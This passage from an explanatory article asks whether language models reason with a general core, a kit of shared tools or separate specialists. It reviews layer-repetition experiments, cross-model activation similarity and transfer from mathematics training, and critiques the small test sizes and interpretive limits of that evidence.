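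The parts of a model are unlikely to vary independently, however. A larger model trained on more and better text should have better parts of every kind. Suppose two tests use m parts each and share none, and any two parts correlate at ρ across models because of these common causes. Then

correlation = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 parts per test and a ρ of only 0.05, the scores correlate at 0.84, because small common influences add up across many parts while the parts' individual differences largely cancel out. A general factor in benchmark scores is therefore compatible with a core, a kit or completely separate specialists.

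If scores on different tasks rise together because developers train larger models on more data of every kind, extra training on mathematics alone may not improve other skills. Comparing many finished models can't show whether such training improves them.

### Running the same layers twice

Improving a general reasoning core should also improve performance on many tasks. Researchers can try this without any training by running part of the model twice. If a model has layers 1 to 6, repeating layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, with no change to the weights.

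In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) reports that repeating a block of about three to five layers can improve reasoning. The useful blocks were usually 10% to 25% of the way through the network or near the end, not in the middle. Six models answered 250 questions on school mathematics, cause and effect, logic and dates.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary score | Score with a repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|
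| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% |

The smaller models improved and the larger ones got worse. A gain of 0.4 points means one more question answered correctly, so only TinyLlama's improvement is large enough to be fairly convincing.

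On a narrower reasoning test, Mistral's score rose from 29.4% to 70.6%, even though its broad score fell. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test was probably very small. Panuganti also reports that moving the block by one layer removes the benefit, and takes this as a sign of a reasoning circuit with precise boundaries. But when someone tries dozens of blocks on a short test, luck will often make the best one look much better than its neighbors.

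The benefits did not consistently extend across tasks either. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, repeating a late block raised the reasoning score by 5.9 points but lowered the mathematics score by 4.0. The method for locating the blocks uses only activation statistics. In a small Qwen model, it chose the same starting layer whether or not the sample text involved reasoning, so it may be detecting a general stage of processing rather than one specific to reasoning.

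Even a large and reliable gain from repeating a block of whole layers would be hard to interpret, because the block contains neurons specialized for several domains, and all of them run twice. Repeating only the neurons or attention heads that several kinds of reasoning share would be a better test for a general reasoning core.

### Models that agree before they answer

If training naturally produced one general method of reasoning, we might expect different models to converge on it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activations of 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems, and repeated some of the comparisons with two models of about 70 billion parameters. It used centered kernel alignment, a score that is close to 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way.

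The researchers divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that there are fewer correct ways to solve a mathematics problem than to answer a question about science or common sense.

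The similarity scores should be read with some caution, because models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained models in the same comparison (0.612). High similarity can come from the architecture and the input, without any learned method. Low similarity in the late layers could come from different ways of writing out an answer.

These results make it less plausible that all models share one method of reasoning, but they don't rule out a general reasoning core within each model. Two models could each use one set of parts for most reasoning and still have learned different sets.

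### The best case for each picture

The best evidence for a core is Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics can also improve a model's programming and conversation. A core in the attention heads, or one that works mainly during long written solutions, would fit both this result and the separate neurons that Han and colleagues found. But a better habit of starting and checking a solution could have the same effect. If the habit explains the gains, more practice at mathematics would help other subjects much less once the model reasons carefully whenever it should, whereas a true core could continue to improve them.

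The kit picture has the most detailed evidence, since researchers have followed particular tools, such as the neurons that add both numbers and months, from one task to another. It also explains why overlap between domains is small but well above chance, since tasks in different fields would share an occasional tool. But it can be made to fit almost any pattern of overlap after the fact. For a proper test, researchers would have to name a tool and predict which tasks use it. They might predict, for example, that counting the people in a story and tracing a loop in a program use the same counter. An average overlap of 3.0% across all pairs of tasks could hide a few pairs that share much more.

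The main evidence for separate specialists is that replacing one domain's neurons did little damage to other domains in all six models. Gains that spread from mathematics to other fields are harder to explain this way, since they would have to come from habits, formats or shared facts. Social reasoning would be a good test of these explanations because it shares little subject matter with algebra. If training on algebra still improved predictions of what people believe, after researchers had controlled for answer format and the habit of writing out steps, the case for separate specialists would be hard to defend.
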